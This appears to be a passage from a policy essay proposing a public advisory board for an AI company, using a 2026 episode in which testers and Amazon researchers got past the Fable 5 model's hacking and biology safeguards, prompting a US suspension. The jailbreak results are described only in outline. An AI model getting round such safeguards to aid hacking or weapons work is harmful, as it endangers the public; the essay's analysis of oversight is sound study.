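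The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, tested Fable's final safeguards against hacking. Within a few hours, it found a way to get the model to answer single questions about hacking. After about two more days, it could sometimes get the model to carry out several steps of an attack, but not reliably a complete attack. The institute was still testing when Anthropic released the model.

Three days after the launch, the US government barred all foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone. Officials had learned that Amazon researchers had found a way past Fable's safeguards. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* called the method narrow and said other public models could find the same software flaws. The Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit,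 pointed out that Anthropic itself had judged the model too dangerous to release without safeguards, so an easy way around them would be serious.

*Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, described the severity as still contested on 26 June. By the end of the month Anthropic had trained another classifier, which it said stopped the Amazon technique more than 99 per cent of the time. The government lifted its order on 30 June, and Fable returned the next day. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that every model the company tested, including a small older one, could reproduce the single working exploit in Amazon's report. These results support Anthropic's view of the incident, although the company ran the tests itself.

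### Supposition: the same months with each board

Everything in the table is hypothetical. One column assumes that Anthropic had the Energy Department's role under the site boards' 2026 charter, and the other assumes that the company followed the proposed contract.

| Date in 2026 | Board on the charter's terms | Proposed board |
|---|---|---|
| 24 February | Knows nothing unless the company chooses to brief it | Hears about the model within about a week of the worrying test results; asks what the 24-hour review covered |
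| 26 March | Reads about the model in the news; can request a briefing | Is already drafting advice on who should get access |
| 7 April | Can comment on a restriction already in force | Asks what safeguards must achieve before a general release |
| 16 April | Sees the public announcement of Opus 4.7 | Asks for regular results from the safeguards on trial |
| 10 May | Has no right to notice | Receives 30 days' notice; its testers begin work |
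| 9 June | Learns of the release along with everyone else | Has the company's written reply; knows that the UK tests are unfinished |
| 12 June | Waits for the company to call a meeting | Sends an expert to read the Amazon report; publishes a view within days |

The charter board would probably have changed nothing. Anthropic would have picked its members and decided when they met. The members could have volunteered advice on 7 April, but the company would not have had to answer it. If Anthropic had adopted the department's separate 90-day target, its reply to that advice would have been due on 6 July, almost four weeks after the launch.

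Such a board might even have done some harm. Members would have found the April restriction easy to support, and the company could have cited their approval in June as a sign that the public trusted its judgement. The company might have told members much more than the charter required, as the site's staff did at Fernald, but members could not have counted on it.

### Supposition: what the proposed board might have changed

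The proposed board would have had little to add to the April restriction, which was cautious and which Anthropic imposed without outside pressure. Its advice would have been more useful on the conditions for lifting the restriction. The plan Willison quotes gives no measurable standard for the safeguards. By June Anthropic had one, expecting the safeguards to survive several days of continuous attack by top experts. If board members had obtained that standard in April, they could have settled what counted as surviving before anyone knew the results. The UK institute's partial success after two or three days would then have counted as either a pass or a fail. Instead, Anthropic interpreted the result itself in the week it wanted to launch.

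Members could also have asked about biological weapons. In April, Anthropic's upper threshold covered a model that could "significantly help" expert-backed teams make weapons far worse than past catastrophes such as COVID-19. By June, it covered a model that could replace the scarce experts whose absence is the main barrier to new weapons. Anthropic judged that Mythos 5 fell short of this, but said this was much less clear than for earlier models. It also thought the model could probably speed up well-resourced expert teams and materially improve their chances, which sounds fairly close to the April wording.

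Anthropic had a respectable reason for changing the threshold. It had said in April that it would probably do so because the threshold, read literally, covered many existing models. The company also gave Fable broad new blocks on biology. But a layperson can ask whether the new model would have crossed the old threshold, and the proposed contract would have required Anthropic to answer before the launch.

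The hardest request to meet would have been to wait for the UK institute to finish. Anthropic probably could not have handed over final safeguards by 10 May, because it doubled the number of people working on them in the month before launch. Trajectory Labs, an outside tester, needed five days to adapt an attack from an earlier version to the launch version. A strict 30-day rule would therefore probably have delayed Fable by some weeks, a real drawback for users. Anthropic might have refused to wait, arguing that nobody had found a universal jailbreak and that it kept 30 days of traffic to catch misuse. Members would at least have had those reasons in writing before the release.

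A delay might not have prevented the shutdown of 12 June. According to Anthropic, the Amazon technique reached only probably harmless work that the classifiers blocked as a precaution, so testers looking for serious attacks could easily have missed it or thought it unimportant. For nearly three weeks, people had to choose between the company's account of how serious the problem was and the government's. The board would have had no power over the government's order, but its experts could have given the public an independent account if Anthropic had let them read the report.

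The board would have had its best chance of making a difference on a smaller matter. Fable launched with limits on helping people build frontier AI models, and the Center for AI Safety reports that Anthropic at first planned to hide from users when these limits applied. Critics objected, and by 11 June the company had made the switch to a weaker model visible. People without technical training can still dislike a product that secretly gives worse answers. A board that heard the plan in May would very likely have complained, and the company could have fixed it easily. Officials at Hanford valued their board for this kind of early warning.

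The incident also raised a question that suits laypeople, which is how severe a jailbreak must be to justify withdrawing a model from hundreds of millions of people. Anthropic and CNAS each proposed a scale for jailbreak severity, based on such things as how much the attacker gains and how easily others could copy the method. Experts can place a jailbreak on either scale, but deciding what level justifies withdrawal is a judgement about acceptable risk. Anthropic invited comments on its draft by email from civil society, among others. The proposed board could have sent formal advice, and Anthropic would have had to give it a reasoned answer.

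### How the design could fail

Vacant seats would be the easiest sign of trouble to notice. The board should publish how long each seat has been empty and why. A few short gaps would mean little, but it would be worrying if the same seats stayed empty, especially those held for the company's critics. Reserves would quickly replace members drawn by lot, so the board should count resignations for those seats instead. If members drawn by lot kept leaving after a few months, the work was probably too technical or the delegates were dominating the discussions.

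Late documents would do more damage at an AI company than at a cleanup site, because a week can be a quarter of the time available. Staff should log when each document was due and when it arrived. They should also watch for the tactic of sending too much at once. The system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 has more than 300 pages, and a board that received it the night before a vote would not have time to read it.

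The company might answer on time without giving reasons. The board's staff could sort every reply into the categories that Sager and Zakaras used at Hanford, and publish the totals each year. Many unanswered points, or few clear promises of change, would be a bad sign. The company should not do the sorting, since the Energy Department's own figures for its boards were far more favorable.

Advice that only endorses existing plans is harder to recognise as a failure because it pleases everyone involved. One test is to compare each recommendation with the company's plans on the day the board sent it. If members asked for nothing new in a year and the company refused nothing, it would be reasonable to suspect that the company had captured the board, though it might simply have planned well. An outside reviewer with access to the confidential papers could tell the difference.

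The technical staff could be captured even if the members were not. The staff would earn less than the company pays and would know its managers well, so some would hope to work there. A ban on joining the company for a year or two after leaving the board would help, but it would make good specialists harder to hire.

### What it could not do even if it worked

The board could not stop a training run. It would hear of a dangerous ability only after the company had found it in an existing model. Its rules also would not cover use inside the company, and Anthropic's staff used Mythos Preview for six weeks before the announcement. Advice about a release could not protect a model from theft either. Anthropic believes that a determined and well-resourced state would have a significant chance of accessing Mythos 5's biological abilities without the safeguards, for example by stealing the model.

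Members could not judge a model's dangers without expert testers, and the testers might not be sure themselves. METR examined whether Mythos 5 could automate AI research and concluded that it probably could not do so reliably on frontier projects lasting several weeks. METR added that a more confident assessment would need more time, more tests and more information from Anthropic. If the company gave the board's own testers too little time or information, members could only report publicly that they had been unable to determine whether the model was safe.
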